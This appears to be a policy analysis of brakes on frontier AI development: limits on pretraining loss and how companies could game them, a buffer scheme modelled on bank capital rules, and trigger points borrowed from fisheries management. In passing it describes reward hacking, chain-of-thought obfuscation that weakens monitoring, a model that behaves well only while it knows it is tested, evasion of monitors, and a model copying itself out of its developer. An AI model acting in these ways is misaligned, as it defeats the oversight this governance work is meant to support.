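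Neither Epoch's capability index nor METR's own changes slope when the loss does. Three METR researchers suggested a reason on 5 December, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Models can also improve by making better use of extra output, for example by reasoning at length before they answer, and this can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes. Mowshowitz reads the data as showing that OpenAI's gains up to late 2025 came mostly from reasoning and other training after pretraining, and that lower loss has contributed more since. Overall progress could then have been fairly steady while its source changed. If so, someone watching only the loss would have been too relaxed in 2025 and would be too alarmed now.

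### Capability gains without a lower loss

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But models then go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Models learn to solve scientific problems, write code and behave like assistants during this stage. Developers measure the loss before it begins, so the loss doesn't reflect any of these gains.

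Kaplan's best evidence comes from OpenAI's own models. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists their losses beside their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, while the loss fell by about 0.002. The best score on the public index takes roughly a year and a half to rise that much. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan therefore says loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities" but no upper bound.

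These cases are striking, but they don't measure how much progress would get past a limit in general. Ivanov estimated this share from the 19 open models, all reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, by fitting a linear equation that predicts a model's capability score from its loss and release date. The coefficient on the date measures how fast scores rise among models with the same loss. It was 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), which is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models as a group improved. A limit on loss could therefore at most halve the speed of progress.

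The 28 points that take two years at today's pace would take almost four under such a limit if the best models overall behave like the open ones, which Ivanov does not assume. The real delay would probably be shorter, because the developers of the 19 models were also free to improve pretraining, while a company under the limit would put all its effort into other ways to improve its models. Reinforcement learning might eventually stop producing gains without better pretrained models, but Larsen and colleagues consider it unclear how soon. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find ways to build stronger models under the same limit.

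Kaplan's more worrying objection is that such a limit could fail to stop development and also make it more dangerous. Companies might pretrain smaller models and apply more reinforcement learning to them. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever a grader scores highly, and a model can learn to get high scores in ways its developers never intended. Pachocki and colleagues found that it can also make models better at controlling what they write in their chain of thought. A limit on loss would therefore protect chain-of-thought monitoring from one threat while increasing the threat from reinforcement learning. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

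A company at the limit can also keep inventing better pretraining methods without using them. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) lists this among the problems that Anthropic raised. Suppose research continues for a year at a pace that would have lowered the loss by 0.156. If the second limit is 0.05 below the first, then by the day researchers reach the milestone, the company has stored up about three times the progress it needs to reach the second limit. Someone could also steal or leak the methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues would rather restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well, though they still think that a delay followed by a jump is usually better than no delay.

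### Raising the loss on purpose

Companies normally want their models to do well on tests, but under a limit on loss, a company close to the limit would want its model to predict the test text slightly worse. Kaplan warns that choices about training and about the format of the evaluation can change the measured loss.

Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never outputs the letter Z. If the test contains a Z, the model's loss is infinite, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, yet the model could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that at once. In a milder version, one in every 200 test tokens could be a piece of formatting that has a ready substitute, and the company could train its model to give that token a probability of one in a billion instead of one in two. The token's negative log probability would rise by about 20, and the average loss by 20 ÷ 200, or 0.1.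 That equals almost eight months of progress at the new rate, and users would hardly notice the change. An auditor who examined the loss token by token would find this trick too, so a determined company would spread the increase over more tokens.

A subtler way to raise a model's loss without making it less accurate is to make it overconfident. Suppose a test always asks for a choice between two tokens. One model is right 80 percent of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 0.8, for a loss of 0.50. A second model is right 85 percent of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 0.99. Its loss is higher, at 0.70, because each confident mistake adds so much to it. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves more generally that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model. Pretrained models tend to be well calibrated, so this is more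 of a problem as a deliberate trick than as an accident.

Auditors could read the training code and data, and could train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. In some cases, though, nobody could say whether the company was cheating. It might switch to predicting several tokens at once, or add a dataset that happens to worsen the loss in a way that is hard to undo. In the discussion under Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that raising the loss with only trivial harm to useful abilities is surely easy. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be simple, but thought that most other plausible measures are easier to game. It is right to compare loss with other measures, since companies will be tempted to evade any limit worth evading. Larsen and colleagues similarly note that a loss figure is at least more concrete than a company's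 promise to write a viable safety case.

### Why companies' figures do not compare

Loss is an average per token, and companies use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose two equally good models give the same 1,000-character text the same overall probability, so that the negative logarithms of the token probabilities add up to 200 for both. If one company's tokenizer cuts the text into 250 tokens and the other's into 320, the first model has a loss of 0.80 and the second 0.63. A rule against training below a loss of 0.70 would stop the second company but let the first continue.

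Davidmanheim pointed out that a shared limit on pretraining loss would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, because its tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. He also complained that a developer acting in good faith would not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting. The OpenAI employees answered that adjusting it isn't hard.

OpenAI's series may have a similar flaw. The company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that its figures may not correct for the change. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which generally means fewer, longer tokens that are harder to predict. Without a correction, GPT-4o and its successors would look worse relative to GPT-4 than they are. Loss would then have fallen faster than 0.022 a year before 2026, and the recent acceleration would be less extreme than it seems.

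The other obstacle is that OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own code as test data for measuring loss, and one company's code may be more predictable than the other's. Kaplan therefore warns against comparing the heights of the two curves. Their shapes are still informative, because a sudden steepening shows up whatever unit is used.

A common test would fix most of this. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens gives both models in the example the same figure, 0.20. Ivanov made a similar adjustment for the 19 open models, tested them all on text from after their training data ended, and found the results for different mixtures of text agreed closely. Individual datasets agreed less well, so a common test should draw on many sources. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could assemble one fairly easily. The tester would have to keep the text secret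 or replace it often, because a company that trained on it would get a misleadingly low loss.

The range from 0.68 to 0.70 applies only to OpenAI's code and, unless OpenAI adjusts for it, to OpenAI's tokenizer. Before anyone could write it into a shared rule, OpenAI would have to run its past models on the common test to show which losses there match the old range. Even a perfectly comparable loss would not measure the effects of reinforcement learning.

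### What Kaplan would measure as well

Mowshowitz complained in late November that Anthropic preferred capability tests to loss but had not named a concrete measure. Kaplan named several in his reply. Faisal reports that Kaplan supports sharing data on loss and would add a capability score, such as the Epoch index, that developers measure after all training. Such a score would have shown the gap between GPT-4o and o3. Kaplan would also test directly whether models can evade the systems that monitor them, and track how much AI is accelerating AI research.

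The monitoring test is the most useful addition for a margin rule because, unlike loss and capability scores, it measures a safeguard. This test of evasion could also serve as Pachocki's missing milestone, if developers agreed on a score that a new monitor had to reach before they crossed the limit. Each measure could have its own limit, so developers would not have to decide how many points on the monitoring test offset a point of capability.

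Larsen and colleagues support even simple limits on loss, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, though they think other ways of slowing development would work better. Kaplan wants outside auditors inside the companies for a similar reason. According to oaoage, he also calls the evidence preliminary and circumstantial, and says there is no reliable science of alignment yet. Even the basic figures are hard for outsiders to check. The lowest point on Anthropic's curve, for example, comes from a model that the company uses internally and has not released.

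## Safety buffers modelled on bank capital rules

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a paper for a July workshop on technical AI governance, Pranav Mehta of MATS Research in Berkeley proposes a system of safeguards based on bank regulation. A model with more computing power, autonomy and reach would need more testing and more reliable behaviour before its developer could use it freely. Separate limits on loss, capability and monitoring would treat the three as unrelated, but a model that can change production software needs stronger safeguards than an equally capable one in a sealed computer. Mehta's proposal is the most explicit so far in which faster scaling tightens the controls.

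### Capital buffers in banking

Most of the money a bank lends comes from depositors and other creditors. The rest, its capital, comes from shareholders and takes the losses first. A bank with £100 billion of loans and £5 billion of capital can lose £5 billion before its creditors lose anything.

Regulators therefore require banks to have a minimum amount of capital. Risky loans require more capital than safe ones, so regulators multiply each loan by a risk weight. A £100 million loan with a weight of 50 percent counts as £50 million of "risk-weighted assets". If the regulator requires capital of 10 percent of risk-weighted assets, the bank needs £5 million of capital for that loan.

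The Basel Committee, through which central banks and bank supervisors agree on common standards, produced its first accord in 1988. Its third, Basel III, followed the 2008 financial crisis and added two buffers on top of the minimum capital requirement. One of them, the *capital conservation buffer*, limits what a bank may pay out when its capital falls close to the minimum, as *Failing Banks* (2025) explains. This is the closest thing in banking to a slowdown triggered by a margin. The margin is the bank's capital minus the required minimum, both in the same unit, and the restriction lifts once the bank rebuilds its capital. Mehta adapts six Basel mechanisms but not the capital conservation buffer.

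Mehta does adapt the *countercyclical buffer*, which rises and falls with conditions in a whole country. Authorities raise it when lending grows dangerously fast and cut it when a crisis arrives, so that banks can use the capital to absorb losses. Their starting point is the credit-to-GDP gap. To calculate it, they take the debts of households and firms as a percentage of GDP and subtract the long-term trend of that percentage. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) converts the gap into a suggested buffer, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets:

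buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

The buffer is zero for gaps below 2 percentage points and 2.5 percent for gaps above 10. The formula applies between those limits, where a gap of 6 gives a buffer of 1.25 percent. Banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase, but a cut takes effect immediately. Authorities may depart from the formula if they explain why.

### Mehta's three measurements

Mehta's scheme covers the models that AI companies use for their own research and operations. Companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and most product regulation applies only at release. In one half of the scheme, company testers, independent researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous abilities, signs of lost control and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which would pass each report to specialists with a response plan ready. The other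 half would use three measurements to set the buffers.

The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how much damage a model could do if its goals turned out to be wrong:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the model's effective training compute. *A* is its autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry so far. *R*, also from 0 to 1, is its reach (the users and systems it could affect) relative to that of the most widely deployed model. ECAR works like risk-weighted assets, with compute as the size of the loan and the other two factors as the risk weight. A sealed-off model would score almost zero however capable it was. Mehta therefore sets a small minimum for *R* above a certain capability level and has the regulator recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changes.

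Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measure how thoroughly people have attacked the model to find its weaknesses. For each tester, the formula multiplies the hours *h* by a weight for independence, *i*, and a weight for access, *a*, and then adds up the results:

CRTH = *h*₁*i*₁*a*₁ + *h*₂*i*₂*a*₂ + …

Access counts as 1.0 for a tester who can examine the model's internals, 0.7 for one who can train it further, 0.4 for one with raised usage limits and 0.2 for one with an ordinary customer connection. Mehta says the hours should also reflect the testers' skill, but the formula has no term for it.

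The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1. It measures how consistently a model refuses harmful requests, follows its developer's policies and uses its tools with restraint, both under hostile prompts and during long tasks. Mehta gives no formula for combining these results. The score is also least able to detect one of the dangers Mehta wants it to reveal, a model that behaves well until oversight weakens. Such a model would behave consistently, and so score well, if it recognised that it was being tested.

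A model's ECAR determines its tier, and each tier sets minimums for weighted testing hours and robustness points. The margin is the number of hours or points above the minimum, which avoids subtracting a safety score from a capability score. But the conversion rate between capability and safety is still unknown, and choosing how many hours each tier requires means assuming one.

### The example of Model X

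Mehta's appendix applies the scheme to a hypothetical Model X, a research agent that about 400 of a company's researchers use. Its effective training compute is 3 × 10^26 operations. Its autonomy is 0.70 because it has many tools, persistent memory and the ability to work for long periods, but isn't allowed to deploy code by itself. Its reach is 0.15, partly because it also writes to an automated code pipeline that feeds production systems.

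3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25

The company has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, so the assessors give ranges of 0.55 to 0.85 for autonomy and 0.10 to 0.25 for reach. The scheme uses the top of each range, which makes secrecy expensive:

3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10^25

The highest tier starts at 5 × 10^25, so the cautious figure puts Model X in it and the central estimate would not. Mehta attributes the difference to the company's partial disclosure and singles out the wide range for autonomy, but the range for reach matters more. If the assessors knew that autonomy was exactly 0.70, the cautious figure would still be 5.25 × 10^25, whereas if they knew that reach was exactly 0.15, it would be 3.8 × 10^25, well below the highest tier.

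Three groups have tested the model:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Hired outside team | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The highest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 short. The company's own team would need another 1,373 hours to close the gap, or about three and a half weeks for ten people. The national institute could close it in 412 hours, but only if the company let it examine the model's internals. The best feature of the formula is that it gives a company in a hurry a good reason to grant outsiders more access.

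The result depends heavily on weights that Mehta chose for illustration. If an hour of the company's own testing counted for 0.65 instead of 0.3, the total would be 1,008 and Model X would pass without more testing. Mehta doesn't support the weights with any study comparing how many flaws each kind of tester finds per hour.

Model X also falls short on robustness, with 0.62 against a required 0.75. It refuses single hostile prompts consistently but becomes less reliable in long tasks under unfamiliar conditions. The company must now:

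- block the model from writing to anything outside an approved part of the network
- suspend its access to the code pipeline until an independent audit
- stop adding users or tools
- have outsiders evaluate it before the regulator reconsiders its tier

The company is still allowed to start training a larger successor to Model X immediately. Mehta's scheme only partly restrains training, because most of its controls govern how a company uses a model internally and how fast the model spreads. Higher tiers require the company to spend more money and time on safety, but the paper sets no limit on training compute or on research into better algorithms.

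The indirect effect could be larger. If AI causes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, as METR guessed, taking agents out of the code pipeline would slow the research behind the next model. A company could respond by putting people back into those steps, which would at least restore some human review. Mehta doesn't estimate the delay, which could be a week or half a year depending on how much the company relies on its agents.

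### Tightening when the whole industry speeds up

Each model's buffer depends on that model, but the countercyclical part of the scheme adds an industry-wide measure, the Capability Surge Index. The index is based mainly on how fast the combined ECAR of the leading companies, whose failure would endanger the rest of the industry, has recently changed. It also uses two faster signals: models crossing dangerous-capability thresholds that the regulator has announced in advance, and the slope of scores on tests of agents. Requirements rise during a surge and relax when progress slows.

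The basic buffer depends on averages over a recent period, because a company can't improve them much by timing a single release. Mehta would use a period of weeks or a few quarters, far shorter than banking's cycles of several years. If a model crosses one of the announced thresholds, controls can tighten immediately, before the average changes.

The paper's abstract says that faster scaling automatically leads to stronger safeguards, but the index does not trigger them automatically. Like the credit-to-GDP gap, Mehta's index is a public figure to which the regulator must respond with reasons, while keeping the final decision. Mehta gives no formula for combining the index's three ingredients and no thresholds equivalent to the credit gap's 2 and 10, so anyone who wanted to use the index would have to devise both.

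Measuring autonomy and reach against the industry's current leader creates a more serious problem. Suppose a rival deploys an agent that is 50% more autonomous than any before it. That agent now sets the standard for a score of 1, so the upper estimate of Model X's autonomy falls from 0.85 to 0.57. Its cautious ECAR drops to about 4.3 × 10^25, which takes it out of the highest tier, although Model X has not changed and the industry has become more dangerous. If every company's models became 50% more autonomous together, no autonomy score would change. The combined ECAR would not reflect the increase, and the regulator would have to rely on the two supplementary signals. A fixed scale would be safer, although Mehta regards this re-anchoring as an advantage for an industry-wide rule.

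Mehta also doesn't explain how to calculate "effective" compute, which in common usage includes the benefit of better algorithms. If a regulator counted only operations, a model trained with 10^26 of them, more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models, would have a cautious ECAR of only 2.1 × 10^25 at Model X's autonomy and reach. That is less than half of what the highest tier requires.

### How well the credit gap warned of crises

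The credit-to-GDP gap has a better record than most warning signals in economics. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, compared how well six indicators separated the periods before banking crises from other periods, using data from 26 countries from 1980 to 2012. The gap did best of the six between two and five years before a crisis.

According to British figures in the Basel Committee's guidance, the gap rose above 2 in the third quarter of 2004, three years before the crisis reached Britain, and reached 10 two years later. An authority following the formula and giving 12 months' notice would have had the full buffer in place just as the crisis began. Giese, Andersen and colleagues also found that the gap gave advance warning of past British banking distress, but cautioned that this did not guarantee it would do so in future.

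Some of this success is built in, because the Committee chose its thresholds after looking at the crises, though Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe had identified the gap as a warning sign by 2002. But the resulting buffer would probably have been too small. The formula stops at 2.5 percent, and the Bank of England's analysis, cited in the Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024), suggests that British banks would have needed 3.5 to 5 percent in 2007.

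In other countries the gap gave no warning. In Germany it averaged about 11 points below trend in the year before the 2007 crisis, and in Switzerland it was only 1.2 points above. The Committee attributes both crises to banks' exposure abroad, which a measure of domestic borrowing can't detect. An index of American AI companies would also miss a surge in China or an attack by a foreign company's agents.

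A long boom can also raise the trend, which narrows the gap and masks the boom. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis report that the Dutch gap signalled danger from 1998 to 2004 and then faded, four years before the crisis. The Committee's 2010 table, which uses lending by Dutch financial institutions, has the gap at 19.5 points in the final year, so the two accounts disagree about whether the gap gave clear warning of the crisis. A moving trend is a worse problem for AI. If ECAR grew by the same percentage every month, an index based on that percentage would stay flat while models became steadily more capable, and the regulator would see no surge.

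The gap is much less useful for deciding when to lower the buffer. Credit often keeps growing after a crisis starts, because firms draw on loans that banks have already promised. *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2011) studied more than 40 crises in 36 countries and concluded that every indicator sometimes gives false signals, so regulators can't avoid using judgement. Many regulators have since stopped relying on an early warning alone. According to the Basel Committee, at least 17 jurisdictions have adopted or are adopting a buffer that stays above zero in normal times, partly because they might not recognise the danger soon enough. Mehta's scheme already has something similar, since each model's own buffer applies even when the industry is calm.

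All this evidence concerns what the gap would have signalled, and there is little evidence on what the buffer does in a boom. The BIS's *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)*, a page from the central banks' organisation that hosts the Committee, dates the buffer's full introduction to January 2019. Slowing lending is also not the buffer's main purpose. The 2010 guidance calls any restraint on a boom "a positive side benefit", and Drehmann and colleagues found little evidence in existing research on whether higher capital requirements reduce lending while a boom lasts. A rule for slowing AI would need to have as its main effect the restraint that is only an uncertain side effect of the buffer.

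An AI safety buffer would also need to work faster. The Basel Committee wanted a signal two to three years before a crisis because banks take a year to raise capital, whereas AI developers could reach a limit on loss within months. AI regulators also lack a record of dozens of past crises to help them choose thresholds.

### How banks gamed their risk weights

Mehta considers gaming the most important way the scheme could fail, and experience with bank regulation supports this view. The second Basel accord let large banks calculate risk weights with their own supervisor-approved models, so a bank that estimated lower risks needed less capital.

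Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) studied what happened in Germany in *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*. Supervisors approved the banks' models one portfolio at a time from 2007, so for several years some loans were under the new system while others were still under the old one. The economists could therefore compare the two systems in the same year, and even for loans to the same firm. Banks reported lower risks for loans under their own models, but more of those loans defaulted. In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and colleagues found that the models underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

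In a summary for the Cato Institute, the economists wrote that banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they had reported as lower, which suggests that the banks knew these loans were riskier than reported. An honest forecasting error could explain the earlier finding, but it can't easily explain this one. The banks that used their own models also expanded their lending by about 9 percent relative to the others. Underreporting helped the largest banks grow, and an AI company that underreported its model's reach would gain in the same way, by keeping its agents at work while more honest rivals restricted theirs.

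When a score combines several estimates, a company can offset a worse result on one by reporting a better result on another. Abbassi and Schmidt (2018), in *A Comprehensive View on Risk Reporting*, found that banks reported lower risk weights on their loans when they faced more risk in their trading, especially if they were short of capital. Similarly, a developer whose agent had become more autonomous could argue for a lower estimate of its reach, leaving the product of the two unchanged. In the Model X example, the company would have much to gain from this because the paper gives minimums for testing and robustness only for the highest tier. An ECAR just below that tier's threshold would free the company from both minimums, unless the regulator set separate ones for lower tiers.

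A company can also raise a score honestly without making its models safer. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that a better safety metric doesn't necessarily mean better safety overall, and recommends improving safety relative to general capabilities. A more capable model might score higher on robustness because it follows complicated policies more reliably, but also be able to do more damage when it fails.

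Mehta offers three remedies. Any trained assessor could use standard tables to score autonomy and reach. Companies would publish both their own ECAR and the standard one, so everyone could see the difference. Outside auditors would check the scores, with penalties for serious misreporting.

The tables follow the latest Basel reforms, which limit how much a bank can gain from using its own models. The bank's risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5 percent of the figure under the standard method. If the standard method gives £100 billion and the bank's model gives £60 billion, the bank must use £72.5 billion. Regulators couldn't blindly copy that percentage, because it would let Model X's company report 4.6 × 10^25 and leave the highest tier. Near a sharp boundary, the reported score must be at least the standard score.

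Penalties look like the weakest of the three remedies. Sizova (2022), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, collected data on banks' revisions to their risk models and found that actual penalties failed to deter misreporting and gave banks little incentive to improve the models. Larger fines might work better, but an auditor first has to establish that a score was wrong. A bank's errors become visible as thousands of loans default or don't, but nobody can observe the "true" reach of Model X in that way.

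Behn and colleagues favour simpler, more transparent rules, and that advice is probably right for AI. A regulator could start with the parts easiest to check, such as the hours outsiders spent testing with full access, and add the autonomy and reach scores once different assessors gave the same model similar scores. However, simple rules can miss differences in risk. The first Basel accord treated very different loans alike, which penalised banks for holding safe ones, and a crude AI rule would restrict some harmless models.

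### What AI companies lack

Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banking fails in three ways. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, so an auditor who finds a mismatch knows that something is wrong, but AI capability has no such accounting identity. Markets also reprice a bank's shares and debts every day as its prospects change, whereas no comparable price tracks the risk from an AI company's models. Finally, a central bank can lend to the surviving banks if the buffers fail, but AI has no lender of last resort.

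A more basic difference than the missing rescuer is that capital absorbs losses, which is why regulators release the buffer in a crisis. A thousand hours of past testing can't make up for any of the damage once a model has copied itself out of the company. Unlike a bank supervisor, the regulator would have to tighten controls in an AI emergency. The word "buffer" therefore suggests a protection that Mehta's measurements don't provide, since they can only make a failure less likely or limit how far a model reaches when it fails.

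Mehta anticipates the objection that ratios and tiers might give false assurance by making guesses look rigorous, and replies that the measurements are provisional and that a voluntary pilot should test and correct them. That is reasonable for a research proposal, but it means no law should yet use the numbers to trigger a slowdown. The paper reports no experiments, and all the weights and thresholds in its example are illustrative. It also assumes that the leading companies comply, and relies on safeguards such as oversight boards and laws that expire to deal with captured or abusive regulators.

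In the proposed tests, one team would simulate a crisis, such as an insider stealing a model or capabilities surging at several companies at once, and another would respond. Organisers would time how quickly the responders sort the reports and contain the problem, and compare the results with current practice. This would be a good trial of the reporting system, but calibrating the buffers would take a separate study that followed many models after their assessment and checked whether those with a robustness score of 0.62 caused more incidents than those with 0.75.

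## Setting the trigger point and the release point

A slowdown that begins on the day the safety margin runs out begins too late, because development continues at full speed while evaluators measure the margin, officials decide what to do and companies carry out the order. The trigger has to leave enough margin to cover that time, plus an allowance for measurement error:

trigger margin ≥ rate of progress × (detection time + decision time + time to take effect) + measurement error

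### How much margin a 120-day reaction needs

Assume that the whole reaction takes 120 days. Forethought recommends measuring the pace of progress every two months, so up to 60 days could pass before a measurement reveals a change. Checking the figures and reaching a decision might take another 40, and winding down training runs 20. Leaving measurement error aside for now, the margin needed on pretraining loss depends on how fast the loss is falling:

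- at the pace before February 2026, 0.022 × 120 ÷ 365 = 0.007
- at the pace since then, 0.156 × 120 ÷ 365 = 0.051

A regulator who had set the trigger at 0.007 in 2025 and left it there would now have 17 days to react instead of 120. The law should therefore fix the formula and let the trigger change with the pace. Weekly measurements would also help, because they would shorten the reaction to 67 days and reduce the margin needed at the current pace from 0.051 to 0.029.

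Time horizons grow by doubling, so the formula for them becomes a ratio. If they double every 3.6 months, a horizon of 27 hours reaches about 58 hours in 120 days. The trigger would therefore have to be slightly below half the level at which safeguards fail, whatever that level is.

The relevant rate is the one during the regulator's reaction, which nobody knows in advance. In Gan's 18-month scenario, capability rises through the upper half of its range in the last three months. A regulator who noticed a problem when capability was halfway through its range and took 120 days to respond would act after the process had finished. It is therefore safer to use the fastest plausible rate than the latest measured one.

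A trigger can also come too early if safety research on weak models reveals little about strong ones. In one variant, Gan assumes that this research becomes three times as productive by the end of the scenario and that half of what researchers learn at the start goes out of date. With a cap on monthly danger about three times looser than usual, a 12-month pause works only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, researchers learn too little, and if it starts later, the danger has already exceeded the cap. That window is about 70 days long, so a reaction that takes 120 days would have to begin before the window opened.

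The formula also assumes that the order stops progress completely. If a throttle only halves the pace and better safeguards take another six months, the loss would fall by a further 0.039 in that time. The trigger would then have to be set at a margin of 0.090 instead of 0.051.

Fisheries managers face the same problem, though the numbers they track change more slowly. According to the California Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Harvest Control Rules*, some set an early-warning threshold above the stock size at which fishing becomes unsustainable, because their estimates are uncertain and management reacts slowly. The formula includes the same two quantities, the uncertainty of the estimate and the delay in responding.

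### False alarms and missed alarms

A false alarm slows development while the margin is still ample, and a missed alarm lets development continue at full speed when it should have slowed. Moving the trigger point reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

Suppose a regulator needs a margin of 0.051, and the measured margin is typically wrong by 0.01 in either direction (a standard deviation, with normally distributed errors). Suppose also that the error stays about the same from one measurement to the next, because the evaluators reuse the same test. The table gives the chance that the alarm has gone off by the time the true margin has shrunk to each level:

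| True margin | Trigger at 0.051 | Trigger at 0.067 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.080 | under 1% | 10% |
| 0.070 | 3% | 38% |
| 0.060 | 18% | 76% |
| 0.051 | 50% | 95% |

With the trigger at 0.051, the regulator has an even chance of being late. Raising it to 0.067 cuts that chance to about 5 percent, which amounts to acting on the pessimistic end of the estimate, but in most cases the slowdown then starts earlier than necessary. The higher trigger starts it about five weeks sooner at the current pace of development, compared with almost nine months sooner at the old pace. The slowdown is therefore brought forward by less time when progress is fast, which is also when a missed alarm would do the most harm.

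Acting on the upper end of an uncertainty interval can slow development too early when the measurement is imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval reaching 66. If the central estimate was right, a regulator with a trigger at 40 hours who acted on the upper end would have slowed development at least six months too early at today's pace of progress. That risk does give companies a reason to help evaluators narrow the interval.

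Fisheries authorities disagree about how cautious to be. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on catches, identifies the stock size below which too few young fish may survive to replace the old. It then adds a margin for uncertainty, aiming in the case of long-lived species to keep the chance of the stock falling below that limit to 5 percent or less (*Advice on fishing opportunities*, 2022). New Zealand treats a limit as breached once the stock is more likely than not below it. The ICES approach suits AI better, because an overfished stock can often recover, while a model that has escaped its developer's control may be impossible to recall.

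Averaging several measurements is the usual remedy for false alarms, but the average lags behind the current value. The Ministry of Fisheries' *Operational Guidelines for New Zealand's Harvest Strategy Standard* (2007) suggest a running average over three to five years, so that managers don't overreact to a single estimate. If a regulator averages the last three two-monthly measurements of loss, the result is two months out of date, and at the current pace the loss has fallen by another 0.026 since then. Even if the measurement errors were completely independent, averaging would reduce the allowance for error by only 0.007. At the old pace, the loss would have fallen by only 0.004 in those two months, so averaging would have been worthwhile.

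### A sudden stop or a graded response

The simplest rule imposes no restrictions until the trigger point is reached, then requires a complete stop. The California guide calls this a threshold rule and compares it with step rules, which tighten restrictions in stages, and sliding rules, which tighten them continuously.

ICES uses a sliding rule. When a stock falls below its trigger level, the advised fishing rate falls in proportion:

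fishing rate = normal rate × stock ÷ trigger level

Suppose boats normally catch 20 percent of a stock each year and the trigger is 100,000 tonnes. If the stock falls to 80,000 tonnes, the rate falls to 16 percent and the catch to 12,800 tonnes, 36 percent less than the 20,000 tonnes boats could take at the trigger. At 50,000 tonnes, the rate is 10 percent and the catch is 5,000 tonnes. If no reduced rate would bring the stock back above its lower limit within the forecast year, ICES advises a catch of zero. An American version, the Pacific council's "40:10" rule, starts cutting the rate when the stock falls to 40 percent of its unfished size and closes the fishery at 10 percent.

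An AI rule could set the permitted speed of capability research in the same way:

permitted speed = normal speed × margin ÷ trigger margin

Under a gradual rule with a trigger at 0.14, a measurement error of 0.01 changes the permitted speed by 7 percent of normal. Under a rule that stops all research at the trigger, the same error could mean the difference between full speed and a complete stop. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, halving the speed requires cutting research computing power by three quarters. A regulator who cut computing power in proportion to the margin would therefore slow research much less than intended.

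The drawback of a graded response is that it has to start much earlier than a full stop. If the permitted speed depends on what the margin was 120 days before, a company whose graded rule started at 0.051 would still be working at full speed when the margin reached zero. If the rule started at 0.102, the margin would still reach zero about 11 months after the trigger. If it started at about 0.14, the margin would last, shrinking more and more slowly to 0.088 after 120 days, 0.046 after 240 and 0.022 after 360. At the current pace, a company would reach 0.14 almost seven months before it reached 0.051. A company can choose an early, mild slowdown or a late, total one, or it can combine them by slowing early and keeping a full stop in reserve, as ICES does.

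A theoretical argument also favours the graded version. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a society that learns about a dangerous technology both by developing it, which can't be undone, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. Restraint now preserves the option of halting later if the technology proves too dangerous. The paper proves that a speed limit that adapts to new information is robust to differences in how a company learns and what it wants. This supports adjusting the pace as evidence arrives, but it doesn't establish how steeply.

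The fisheries model has one serious weakness as a guide. Fish breed, so a smaller catch usually lets the stock recover, but pretraining loss doesn't go back up when a company slows down. The safety margin widens only if people improve the safeguards. A slowdown that left safety research unchanged would give people more time to do that, but wouldn't restore the margin by itself.

Fisheries scientists also test their rules before using them, and AI regulators should do the same. Dunn (2024), in *Management procedures for hake (Merluccius australis) in the Sub-Antarctic*, describes simulations of a hake stock under several candidate rules, including the delay between the assessment and the new catch limit. The Ministry of Fisheries' *Harvest Strategy Standard for New Zealand Fisheries* (2008) requires that, in such simulations, the chance of breaching the upper or "soft" limit be at most 10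 percent and the chance of breaching the lower or "hard" limit be at most 2 percent. A regulator could test an AI rule over simulated years in the same way, including one in which the loss suddenly starts falling seven times as fast.

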